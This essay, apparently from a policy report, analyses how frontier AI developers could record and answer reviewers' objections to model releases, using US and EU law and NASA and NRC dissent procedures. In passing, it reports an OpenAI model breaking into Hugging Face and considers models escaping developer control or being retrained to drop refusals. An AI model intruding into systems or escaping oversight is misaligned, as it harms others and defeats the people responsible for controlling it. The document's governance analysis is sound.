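In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. Courts limit demands that are out of proportion to the case, but they don't exempt documents for being candid or embarrassing. In federal court, an employee's statement about their own area of work usually counts as the company's statement, so the hearsay rule would not keep an objection like Vold's out of a trial. Even if the objection didn't prove that the filter was weak, it could prove that the company had been warned.

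Proof of a warning matters most for punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. A California jury can award them only if a company consciously disregarded other people's safety and an officer, director or managing agent was at fault. A dissent record sends each objection to the decider and the board, so it warns the people whose knowledge a plaintiff would need to prove.

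In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), internal safety warnings became evidence. In 1972 a car hit a stalled Ford Pinto from behind on a California freeway, and the Pinto caught fire. The fire fatally burned the driver and disfigured Richard Grimshaw, who was 13. The plaintiffs relied on Ford's crash tests, in which the fuel tank had failed at around 20 miles an hour. Harley Copp, a former executive who had run the crash-testing programme, testified that senior managers approved the car knowing the tank was vulnerable. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeals court upheld the reduced award.

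The tests hurt Ford's defence because managers knew the results and went ahead anyway. If Ford had not run the tests, its defence would have been stronger, but the car would have been just as dangerous.

A lawyer who considers only how a written objection would affect a trial will therefore overestimate its cost to the company. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of causing harm that would cost the company $200 million in court, and evidence that the company ignored a written objection would raise that to $300 million. If the objection has no other effect, it raises the expected cost from $4 million to $6 million. If it also leads to fixes that reduce the chance of harm by a third, fewer people are likely to be hurt and the expected cost returns to $4 million.

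Having no record can also be expensive. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware for failing to oversee safety. In 2021 the court let the main claim proceed because it could reasonably infer from Boeing's documents that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that managers had no regular procedure for bringing safety problems to the directors. The case settled for $237.5 million.

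Such claims rarely succeed, because shareholders have to show that directors acted in bad faith, not just that they made a mistake. Once the directors of an AI company had received Vold's objection, a record that they asked questions and got a reasoned answer would help their defence, whereas a record that they did nothing would help the shareholders suing them.

### Why lawyers cannot simply make the record private

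Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers if their purpose was to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so Vold could refuse to reveal what the lawyer asked but would still have to say whether testers had tried splitting requests.

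Attorney-client privilege would also be hard to claim for routine objections. Federal courts in California ask whether legal advice was the primary purpose of a communication, and a reviewer who explains why a filter might fail is mainly helping the company make a product decision. Copying a lawyer on the email doesn't change that purpose. A separate protection covers documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, but a developer reviews every release whether or not it expects one.

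Google trained staff to include lawyers in sensitive emails and ask for their advice. In April 2025, the judge in the federal case over its advertising technology wrote that Google's misuse of attorney-client privilege, together with its failure to preserve evidence, might well deserve sanctions, though she imposed none.

If a developer did succeed in making the record privileged, it would lose much of the benefit of keeping one. The privilege belongs to the company, so management could stop reviewers from disclosing their own objections. Showing the record to METR or a regulator would usually waive the privilege against everyone else too, because most federal appeals courts do not let a company waive it for only one outsider. California's general whistleblower law does not stop employers from enforcing lawyer-client confidentiality, so an employee who sent a privileged objection to the state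 might lose some protection.

If Vold thinks a sentence in the safety report may be illegally misleading, the company should get confidential legal advice about it. The lawyer can give that advice in a separate memo, and the technical objection can stay in the ordinary record.

### Directors' dissents

Lawyers who discourage staff from objecting in writing often tell directors who disagree with a decision to insist that their objection be recorded. Section 174 of Delaware's corporation law makes directors personally liable for unlawful dividends and share purchases, but a director who dissented can escape liability by having the dissent entered in the minutes. The section does not cover dangerous products, but Delaware courts have generally declined to hold directors liable for a decision they took no part in.

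The Model Business Corporation Act, which many other states have adopted in some form, is broader. Under section 8.24, a director who attends a meeting is presumed to agree with any action the board takes there. To avoid this, the director can object at the start to holding the meeting, have a dissent or abstention entered in the minutes, or give written notice of the dissent or abstention before the meeting ends or immediately afterwards. A director who voted for the action cannot use this protection.

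Employees on a sign-off group get no such protection under either law, but they need it less, because shareholders rarely have grounds to sue an ordinary employee over a corporate decision. California also generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur by doing their jobs. Senior staff face more legal risk, because a Delaware court held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that corporate officers must make a good-faith effort to report serious problems in their own areas. A head of safety might therefore want proof of having passed on a warning.

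The bigger danger for most reviewers is dismissal. Dissenting does not protect a director against that either, because shareholders can vote a director off the board for being difficult.

### What shareholders can see

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible mismanagement. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is OpenAI's main operating company. Courts used to order some companies to hand over emails as well as formal board papers, but Delaware narrowed the right in March 2025.

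A shareholder can now normally get board and committee minutes, along with materials the directors received "in connection with" action they took. The shareholder must describe the purpose of the request and the records sought in reasonable detail, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. To get anything else, such as an internal email, the shareholder must usually show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the document is essential. A company can't defeat the request by failing to keep minutes, since a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

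Shareholders therefore mostly cannot obtain objections that stay within the sign-off group until someone sues and ordinary discovery applies. Objections sent to the board are harder to classify. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board normally receives a Risk Report and the internal feedback only after executives have approved the report. The board has taken no action at that point, so the narrower right may not cover the feedback. But the board itself must approve the report when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on how much risk its models add to the risk other developers already impose. Feedback the directors received for that vote would very likely count as board material.

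A developer should not try to avoid this by withholding objections from its directors. Boeing's directors had legal trouble partly because their board papers contained so little about safety.

### What the new AI laws require

None of the main rules for frontier developers requires a company to record dissent. California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (amended text in New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

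| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting a release | Publish how the company reviews risks and safeguards before deploying a model; publish a summary of the risk assessment by launch | Nearly identical | Send the EU's AI Office a justification for accepting the risks and an account of how the company decided to proceed |
| Internal reporting | Large developers must offer an anonymous channel | No provision | Promote a "healthy risk culture", for example by letting staff challenge decisions |
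| Retaliation | Illegal for certain safety reports | No provision, though the state's general labour law applies | Not retaliating against staff who inform the authorities is listed as a sign of a healthy culture |
| Recording dissent | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In use; the European Commission could enforce the underlying duties from August 2026 |

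The EU Code comes closest to requiring a dissent record, since one would be a convenient way for a company to prove that it lets staff challenge its decisions. But the Code lists letting staff challenge decisions only as an example of good practice, and a company could do that in unrecorded meetings.

California and New York could still make a dissent record binding indirectly, because both require a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes. If the framework promised that the board would receive every objection before launch, withholding one would break the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million in California. The law would also protect employees who reported the missing objection, since they would be reporting a violation. This legal force is probably the best reason for everyone else to want the promise in the framework, though company lawyers will see it as a reason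 to leave the promise out.

A developer's promise might have no legal force if it is in the wrong document, so the developer needs a lawyer to check where it belongs. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles requirements such as those in California's SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework, not its older Preparedness Framework, as the document that meets California's requirement.

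New York may eventually go further, because the state's new AI office can consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It might be able to ask for a count of objections without a new statute. For now, the office is still registering companies. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened in November and that a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027. New York's attorney general has created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

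Congress has not replaced these state laws. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and SB 53 gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). As of early December, there still seems to be no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI.

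### Which objections the law protects

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Members of a sign-off group almost certainly qualify. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, so an objection filed inside the company can count as a protected report.

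The requirement for the objection's content is harder to meet. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

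Vold's objection would probably fail this test. Vold predicted at least $100 million of damage, a tenth of the threshold, from attackers using the model as a tool. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a cyberattack directed by a person is not covered, however large. Vold could try to qualify by predicting a billion dollars of damage from a model acting alone. A law that protects only the most alarming predictions gives reviewers a reason to exaggerate, which would make their probabilities less useful.

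Garside, who supported the release, might have the better legal claim, because the December drill contradicted the safety report's sentence about stopping misuse campaigns within 24 hours. If the company published that sentence, it might be materially misleading readers about how it manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about either, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If the company explained to Garside why it still believed the sentence, its reply would be important evidence of whether that exception applies.

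SB 53 protects someone who reports that a developer "has violated" the law, but reviewers object before the company publishes anything, when the violation hasn't yet happened. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would break the law. That might cover a reviewer who refuses to approve a false statement, but a lawyer would need to advise on the particular case.

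| What the reviewer says | Likely position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| "The tests were too weak to justify release." | Professional disagreement |
| "The model could help criminals do $100 million of damage." | Professional disagreement |
| "The model could escape our control and kill hundreds of people." | Protected, if the danger is specific and the reviewer has reasonable cause to believe it |
| "We skipped a review that our published framework requires." | Protected, with reasonable cause |
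| "Our published safety report is misleading about catastrophic risk." | Protected, with reasonable cause |

Legal protection depends on where a person works and whether they are an employee or a contractor. LawAI notes that California's SB 53 does not cover contractors or outside evaluators, who do much of the safety testing. New York's general labour law covers contractors and can protect a report of serious danger to even one person. British law also protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, so a reviewer at Google DeepMind in London may have more protection than a colleague in California.

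Where SB 53 applies, it protects employees fairly well. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees. LawAI is less positive about the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation, although an employee who sues can also recover damages.

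A dated objection would help an employee prove when they spoke up and who knew. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. Her concerns included child safety, so they might not have met SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, however well she had documented her objection.

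### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or by name. They can choose whether the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not work under that officer, and a board member must be available to receive complaints about the officer's conduct. Anthropic promises to investigate, document its findings, protect the person from retaliation, and update the board every quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

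These are good terms, but they cover only breaches of the policy. Someone who thinks Anthropic followed every step and still reached the wrong conclusion would instead give internal feedback on the Risk Report. The policy does not extend its promise about retaliation to people who give that feedback.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations or about how the company is implementing the framework, through a separate Raising Concerns Policy that forbids retaliation. "Implementation" is broader than "noncompliance", and a reviewer could argue that it covers a badly judged release. But the Frontier Governance Framework, the document with legal force in California, mentions employees raising problems only as one way to detect safety incidents. Neither company clearly promises to protect a reviewer who simply disagrees with a release decision.

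SB 53 also requires both companies to run an anonymous reporting channel and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. At least quarterly, the company must share reports and its responses with officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. A dissent record could not replace this channel, because reviewers sign their objections. Employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation covers them only if they have reasonable cause to believe it. LawAI warns that an employee who has only a good-faith belief could lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

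### Keeping, sharing and wording the record

The company should promise in writing not to punish anyone for an honest entry, whether or not the law protects it as a report. This would cover Vold and remove the incentive to exaggerate a prediction to reach a legal threshold. The promise should also specify what reviewers may tell outside evaluators, since OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed in October disagreed about that. An employment lawyer should draft it as a contract term, because a general policy statement may be hard to enforce.

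Developers should keep entries for a fixed period, perhaps five years after they retire the model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already require them to keep any information they redact from the safety documents they must publish under those laws for five years. A developer can't fully retire a model once its weights are published, so records for those models should be kept longer. Flattering and awkward entries must follow the same schedule. Once a developer reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must stop deleting relevant records, and a lawyer should decide when that point has come. Developers with European customers should also check whether EU rules require a longer period.

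The secretary should keep the record outside the legal department and control access to it. Lawyers can review a version before it leaves the company, but they should not edit the original. A confidentiality agreement with METR or another evaluator will limit what the evaluator publishes, but won't necessarily stop a court from demanding the evaluator's copy.

Reviewers should write about evidence and expected harm, and avoid words such as "negligent" or "illegal" unless they mean them. The form can include a separate question about whether the reviewer believes anyone has broken a law or company policy. If the reviewer answers yes, the secretary should explain how to use the reporting channel and leave the technical objection in place. The decider should answer every objection in writing before launch, because an unanswered objection would probably look worse in court than one the company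 had considered and rejected. The answer can be as short as two sentences explaining why the company will accept the risk.

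## Responding to objections and checking that the record works

When a member of the FOMC dissents, the chair does not have to reply, nobody reviews the decision, and the interest rate the committee chose takes effect anyway. This is acceptable because the committee soon meets again. A slightly wrong rate does limited damage before then, and a dissenter who was right can make the same argument again with newer data.

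A reviewer who objects to an AI release may not get another chance to do so. A developer therefore needs rules about who must respond, how quickly, and what happens to the launch in the meantime. It also needs a way to check the record, because a file with no objections could mean that everyone agreed or that nobody dared to object.

### How much of a release a developer can undo

A developer can switch off a model that only its own staff use, but the model may already have done damage, as an OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face. If customers use the model on the developer's servers, the developer can tighten a filter or block a function within hours, but it can't take back attack code that users have already obtained. Withdrawing the model also gets harder as customers build products on it. A developer that would have accepted a week's delay before launch may refuse to switch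 off a model that thousands of businesses rely on.

Once a developer has published the weights, it can't do any of this. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

A staged release gives objectors another chance to make their case, as the next FOMC meeting does for a dissenter. If the developer starts with 200 vetted customers and schedules a new decision after 30 days, a reviewer who lost the first argument can come back with a month of evidence. This only works if the wider launch requires a new approval. If it happens automatically unless somebody stops it, the objector is worse off than before, because the company has already announced the product.

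### Challenger, Columbia and NASA's formal dissent

NASA, the US space agency, requires managers to respond to a formal objection, and two accidents help explain why. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold because rubber seals in the boosters might fail. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled their engineers and told NASA to go ahead. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know the engineers had objected.

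In January 2003, foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. One engineer wrote a strongly worded email but never sent it. Columbia broke up on its way home, again killing seven people. Thiokol's engineers had made a clear objection that did not reach the top decision-makers, whereas the doubts about Columbia never took a form that obliged anyone to answer them.

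NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges to be against the agency's interests and important enough for higher management to review promptly. Preferences do not count. The older training slides in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* give the example of an engineer who would have done something differently but "can live with it". The dissenter must also specifically ask NASA to record and resolve the disagreement.

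The process has five steps:

1. The dissenter tries to settle the matter with the people responsible for the decision.
2. If that fails, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and their recommendations.
3. The manager at the next level up makes a decision, and the manager above that one receives notice of the dispute.
4. The dissenter gets the decision in writing, and it goes into the project's records.
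5. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal one level at a time, as far as NASA's Administrator.

In an emergency, the two sides can present the dispute orally and write it up afterwards. NASA promises a "timely" review but sets no deadline.

The joint document is probably the part most worth copying. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* points out that even when the two sides fail to agree, their document gives the next manager an efficient summary of the issue. A joint document also makes it harder to pass on a conclusion without the objection to it, which is what Thiokol's managers did.

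NASA also has "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and health, who guide dissents through the process. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the project they oversee does not fund them, so engineers can take doubts to someone whose budget doesn't depend on the launch.

The system was tested in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, refused to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery because they wanted NASA to redesign part of the foam first. Their objection reached the person deciding, Administrator Michael Griffin, who overruled them and explained why in public. The flight went well, but that is weak evidence that Griffin was right, since even a quite dangerous launch usually succeeds. Scolese and O'Connor let the decision stand because the crew of a damaged shuttle could have taken shelter on the International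 Space Station, whereas a developer publishing its weights would have no such fallback.

It is hard to tell how often NASA's process changes a decision. NASA's training slides mention numerous cases in which a dissent led to improvements, but an agency teaching its staff to use a procedure has a strong incentive to report such cases. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of dissent channels at six US agencies by the watchdog group POGO, found few public cases in which using a channel led to change. Some successes may be missing from that count, because a manager can fix a problem without leaving much of a public record.

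### Two procedures at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, has one procedure for objections before a decision and another for objections afterwards.

Before the NRC issues a document, such as a safety evaluation, it sends the draft round for signatures. Under a directive from the NRC (2020), an employee who wrote, contributed to or had to review the draft can refuse to sign and file a "non-concurrence". The employee explains the objection on a form, their supervisor adds comments, and a coordinator examines the objection alongside the draft. An executive senior to the person issuing the document then approves the response, normally before the document goes out. Contractors cannot use this procedure.

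An NRC employee can also ask to come off the list of signatories without filing an objection. The supervisor must tell the others on the list about the disagreement, but the NRC deletes the employee's name from the official copy, so someone reading that copy years later can't tell that anyone withdrew. If a reviewer withdraws from a release decision, the developer's dissent record should show an abstention and the reason for it.

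Once the NRC has taken a position, an employee or contractor can challenge it with a "differing professional opinion". The NRC (2023) set these goals for handling one:

| Step | Goal, in business days |
|---|---|
| A programme manager checks that the objection qualifies | 10 |
| The two sides try to settle it informally | 10 |
| The agency appoints a panel, normally of three people | 10 |
| The panel investigates and reports | 75 |
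| A senior manager decides | 30 |
| **Total** | **135** |
| The objector files an appeal, if unhappy | 15 |
| The agency's top official, or the commissioners, decide the appeal | 77 |

The panel normally includes someone from a list the objector suggests. Its chair cannot be the objector's supervisor, and its members should have no authority over the objector. Before investigating, the panel asks the objector to agree to a short summary of the dispute, so that it doesn't spend months on the wrong question. But the senior manager can reject the panel's conclusions, contractors have no right of appeal, and the objector must keep doing any work the decision requires.

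The full process, with an appeal, could take 227 business days, or more than ten months. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, describes a case in which even the first stage would have been too slow. An emergency generator exploded during a test at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. The plant's licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days without the generator, and the NRC approved requests to extend this to 21 days and then 62. NRC staff filed differing professional opinions against the approvals. On the first stage's timetable of 135 business days, about six months, they would have had an answer long after the 62 days ended.

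The NRC has since cut its target for resolving a non-concurrence from 59 business days to between 11 and 15, and its target for a differing professional opinion to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The agency now ranks each objection by its importance to safety, checks whether it has answered the same objection before, and frees the staff assigned to a case from other work. Two trial non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 business days. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said the reviews would be just as thorough.

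Two trials can show that the NRC can work faster, but not that it reaches the right answers, and neither trial involved the procedure with the largest cut. The changes also came while Congress and the White House were pressing the agency to license reactors more quickly. Still, the idea of matching effort to importance is older than that pressure. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, reported that managers and staff broadly agreed on it. The main danger is probably in the ranking, because whoever rates an objection as minor has already largely decided its outcome.

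### How often NRC staff object, and what happens to them

The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, and its staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less. Staff settle many disagreements in ordinary conversation, as the agency intends, but fear also seems to discourage them from using the procedures.

In 2013 the NRC surveyed people who had filed non-concurrences. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that 75 percent said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 percent felt excluded from work, and 25 percent thought they had missed a promotion. Only 32 percent believed that the agency had fully considered their views. These are the perceptions of a small group, and people who felt badly treated may have been more likely to reply. But a 2010 audit by the NRC's inspector general, an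 internal watchdog, confirmed that several people's ratings fell right after they objected, though it could not show that the objections caused the drop.

The audit appears in a reprisal study, released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), that also covers surveys of the whole staff. In 2015, about 62 percent of employees were willing to use the procedures. About 15 percent were not, and 82 percent of those, or roughly one employee in eight, gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. Yet the agency could find only about five reports of reprisal over three years. A developer that receives no complaints of retaliation should not conclude that its reviewers feel safe.

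The longer trend is more encouraging. The share of staff who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent in 2015, although nearly all of the rise came before 2009. After the reprisal study, NRC's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* described plans for training, new survey questions and a neutral way to investigate claims of retaliation. The 2023 directive refers to a separate policy for handling such claims. It is unclear how much difference these measures have made.

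NRC employees have a union, civil service protections and a written ban on reprisals for using these procedures. Most reviewers at AI companies have none of these. A developer that copied the NRC's forms without its protections would probably get fewer objections than the NRC does.

### What an objection should trigger

A developer could attach any of five consequences to an objection:

| Consequence | Objections it suits | Time it takes | How it can go wrong |
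|---|---|---|---|
| Written reply from the decider | All of them | An hour or two | The decider signs a stock answer |
| Notice to the board | All of them | None, if the secretary sends it early enough | The directors read it and do nothing |
| Short delay | Serious harm, where a test or repair could settle the matter in days | Up to five working days | A member uses it to stall |
| Second review | Harm that could kill many people, or any serious harm from a release the developer can't undo | Two to four weeks | The new reviewers share the old ones' assumptions |
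| Veto | Breach of a fixed requirement, such as a compulsory test that nobody ran | Until someone meets the requirement | The holder blocks a safe release, or gives in to pressure |

A reply should address the specific claim, either accept it or give evidence against it, and name anyone who has agreed to act on it, with a date. Harrison notes that managers at the US Food and Drug Administration who reject a recommendation in a dispute must write a memo explaining why. A developer could apply the same rule when a second review supports the objector and the decider still chooses to launch. The memo should go to the board before the launch.

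The hard choice is how much power to give a single objector. Suppose each of nine members wrongly objects to 3 percent of safe releases, and each notices the problem in 20 percent of dangerous ones. If their judgements are independent, the results depend heavily on how many objections it takes to stop a launch:

| Objections needed | Safe releases stopped | Dangerous releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
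| One | 24% | 87% |
| Two | 3% | 56% |

If every member had a veto, the developer would block almost a quarter of its safe releases. If it required two objections, it would rarely block a safe release but would miss 44 percent of the dangerous ones. But members read the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, so vetoes would stop fewer releases of both kinds than these figures suggest. The trade-off still remains, which is a good reason to keep the first response mild. One objection should trigger a five-day delay, and two should trigger a second review. If the developer is about to publish weights, one objection should trigger the second review.

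Delays must end automatically so that objectors cannot hold up a release indefinitely, which is also why OpenAI does not let its advisers do so. Each release should have only one delay, however many people object. With eight releases a year, the delays would then total at most 40 working days. An executive racing a competitor would hate this, but it would happen only if a group objected to every release, and that would suggest a larger problem with either its members or the models.

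If an objection triggers only a reply and a notice, there is also a danger that everyone follows the rules while nothing about the release changes. Reviewers would soon notice and decide that objections weren't worth writing. To outsiders, the lack of objections can look like agreement, whereas everyone can see the delays that obstruction causes. Companies will therefore tend to guard too much against obstruction and too little against ignoring reviewers.

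A veto suits questions of fact better than questions of judgement. For example, if the company's framework requires a test, the head of safety could reasonably refuse to proceed until someone has run it. A veto over whether the remaining risk is acceptable would make its holder the real decision-maker, and every executive who wanted the launch would pressure that person. The board should be able to lift a veto, but only in writing.

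Someone also has to decide how severe an objection is. At the NRC, the objector rates the issue's urgency, complexity and importance for safety as high, medium or low, and other staff screen it. People would exaggerate to get a delay if the objector's rating were final, and a decision-maker who could change it would downgrade serious objections just before a deadline. A developer could let the objector's rating stand unless two other members of the sign-off group who don't work on the launch vote to lower it. The record should include their names and reasons.

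### Comparing the record with an anonymous poll

To find out how much disagreement the record misses, a developer can ask the reviewers privately. Suppose it makes eight release decisions in a year, with nine members taking part in each, which gives 72 positions. The record contains 3 objections. In an anonymous poll, members say on 12 occasions that they would not have released the model on the proposed terms. If those 12 include the 3 on record, the share captured is:

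3 / 12 = 0.25

Members objected in 17 percent of their private positions but in only 4 percent of their recorded ones, so the record captured about one quarter of the objections. Meade made a similar comparison between what FOMC members said in meetings and how they voted, using transcripts where this one uses a poll.

Some of the nine missing objections may not be real. Saying no in a poll is easy, and someone who watched a filter fail in March may wrongly remember having doubted it in January. It would therefore be better to poll members within a week of each decision, using the form's question, and seal the answers until the end of the year. The total also doesn't show who disagreed. One member might have opposed all eight releases, or nearly everyone might have opposed one or two.

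Anonymity is weak in a group this small. If the poll shows one private objection to a release, colleagues can often guess whose it was, and if it shows nine, they know everyone objected. So few people in the NRC's reprisal study had filed objections that the agency blacked out their survey results before releasing it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* reported that 100 percent of the 2016 responses about differing professional opinions described negative consequences, though these could have come from a single person.

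Researchers sometimes protect survey respondents with a technique called randomised response. Each member might privately draw a random number and, a quarter of the time, have to answer "no" whatever they think. Nobody could then infer much from an individual answer, and the pollster could subtract the expected number of false ones. But with only 72 answers, a true total of 12 could easily produce an estimate from 3 to 21, so the developer couldn't be confident that the poll had found more objections than the record.

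The more practical solution is to have an outsider collect the answers and report only the yearly total. Management should not turn the captured share into a target, because members could raise it by filing objections they don't believe.

### Scoring the forecasts

If objections contain probabilities, the developer can check them. A common method is the squared error, also known as the Brier score. The event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the square of the difference between that number and the forecast. Lower scores are better. Suppose the group gives a 5 percent chance that outsiders will get past a filter by March, and an objector gives 30 percent:

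| | Group (5%) | Objector (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| It happens | (1 − 0.05)² = 0.9025 | (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 |
| It does not happen | (0 − 0.05)² = 0.0025 | (0 − 0.30)² = 0.09 |

The objector scores much better than the group if the event happens and slightly worse if it doesn't. One result proves very little, because an event with a 30 percent chance usually doesn't happen. Over 20 such forecasts, where a lower total is better, the group wins if the event happens three times (2.75 against 3.00) and the objector wins if it happens four times (3.40 against 3.65). A developer would need several years of forecasts before treating anyone's score as a sign of skill.

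Scoring forecasts by squared error also discourages exaggeration. Someone who believes the chance is 10 percent can expect a score of 0.09 if they write 10 percent, and a worse score of 0.13 if they write 30 percent to get attention.

Scoring does not work for rare catastrophes. Suppose an objector thinks each release has a 1 percent chance of causing one, while the group thinks the chance is 0.1 percent. Even if the objector is right, there is a 45 percent chance that 80 releases, or ten years' worth, will pass without a catastrophe. After each quiet release the group scores 0.000001 and the objector scores 0.0001. Lower is better, so the group stays ahead until a catastrophe happens. By then people can tell who was right without a score, and the company may no longer exist.

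The developer should instead score the early signs that members name in their entries, for example:

- an outsider publishes a reusable way round a safeguard
- a second team repeats a safety test and gets a clearly worse result
- staff take longer than promised to respond to a misuse alert
- customers find a dangerous ability that the safety report said the model lacked
- the company has to restrict a function within 90 days of launch.

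A reviewer who is good at predicting smaller problems, such as broken filters, may still be bad at predicting catastrophes, such as a model trying to escape its developer's control. The scores are better evidence of the group's general habits. If the group keeps giving a 5 percent chance to events that happen a quarter of the time, its reassurances about larger dangers deserve less trust.

Acting on an objection can also make the objector's forecast look wrong. If the decider adds weekend cover because a reviewer predicted slow responses, and responses then improve, the reviewer should not get a bad score. The developer should score only forecasts about the release that actually took place, and someone other than the objector and the decider should judge whether the predicted event occurred.

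### Signs that the record has stopped working

Harrison concluded that the number of objections can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so on its own it doesn't measure whether a procedure works.

A long run of unanimous approvals should still worry a board. If members privately oppose one release in six, as in the invented poll, and their views are independent, all nine would approve a given release about 19 percent of the time. The probability of eight unanimous decisions in a row would be about two in a million. Members' views are not independent, so the true probability is much higher, but a board that goes a full year without an objection ought to ask for a poll.

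Objections can also become routine. A member might file the same paragraph about every model, or an assigned critic might write five mild complaints just to fill the five spaces on the form. The auditor can check whether each objection mentions anything specific to the model and whether the stated probabilities ever change from one objection to the next.

The auditor can test for stock replies by taking ten objections and their replies, shuffling the replies, and asking an engineer who wasn't involved to match them up. If the engineer can't, the decider has not been answering the objections. The auditor should also count how often an objection led to a change in the release, a new test or a different safety report. If none has done so in two years, members have probably noticed that their objections have no effect.

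The most serious disagreement may never reach the record. According to the NRC's reprisal study, employees who are afraid to raise concerns may go to Congress, interest groups or the media, or may say nothing at all. An AI company's reviewers could similarly settle their disagreements in private messages before the form opens, or resign. The NRC asks departing staff why they are leaving, and 7 percent of those who answered between 2014 and early 2017 named fear of reprisal as a factor. A developer could ask the same question of anyone who leaves the company or the sign-off group, with someone outside management holding the interview. A single resignation is weak evidence of a problem, but three from the same safety team after the same launch would be a strong warning to the board, even if the record for that launch contained no objections.

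### Who could audit the record

To judge whether a reply answered an objection, the auditor needs technical knowledge and access to confidential test results. To look for retaliation, the auditor also needs personnel files, including ratings, pay and promotions for perhaps two years after each objection. Three objections a year are too few for statistics to help much, so the auditor has to read each case, as the NRC's inspector general did.

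An outside evaluator such as METR could do the technical part, run the poll and score the forecasts. It would understand the evidence, but it may hesitate to embarrass the company, which it depends on for access to models. An internal auditor who reports to the board could examine the personnel files, since few companies would show those to outsiders. Lawyers who defend the company should do neither job.

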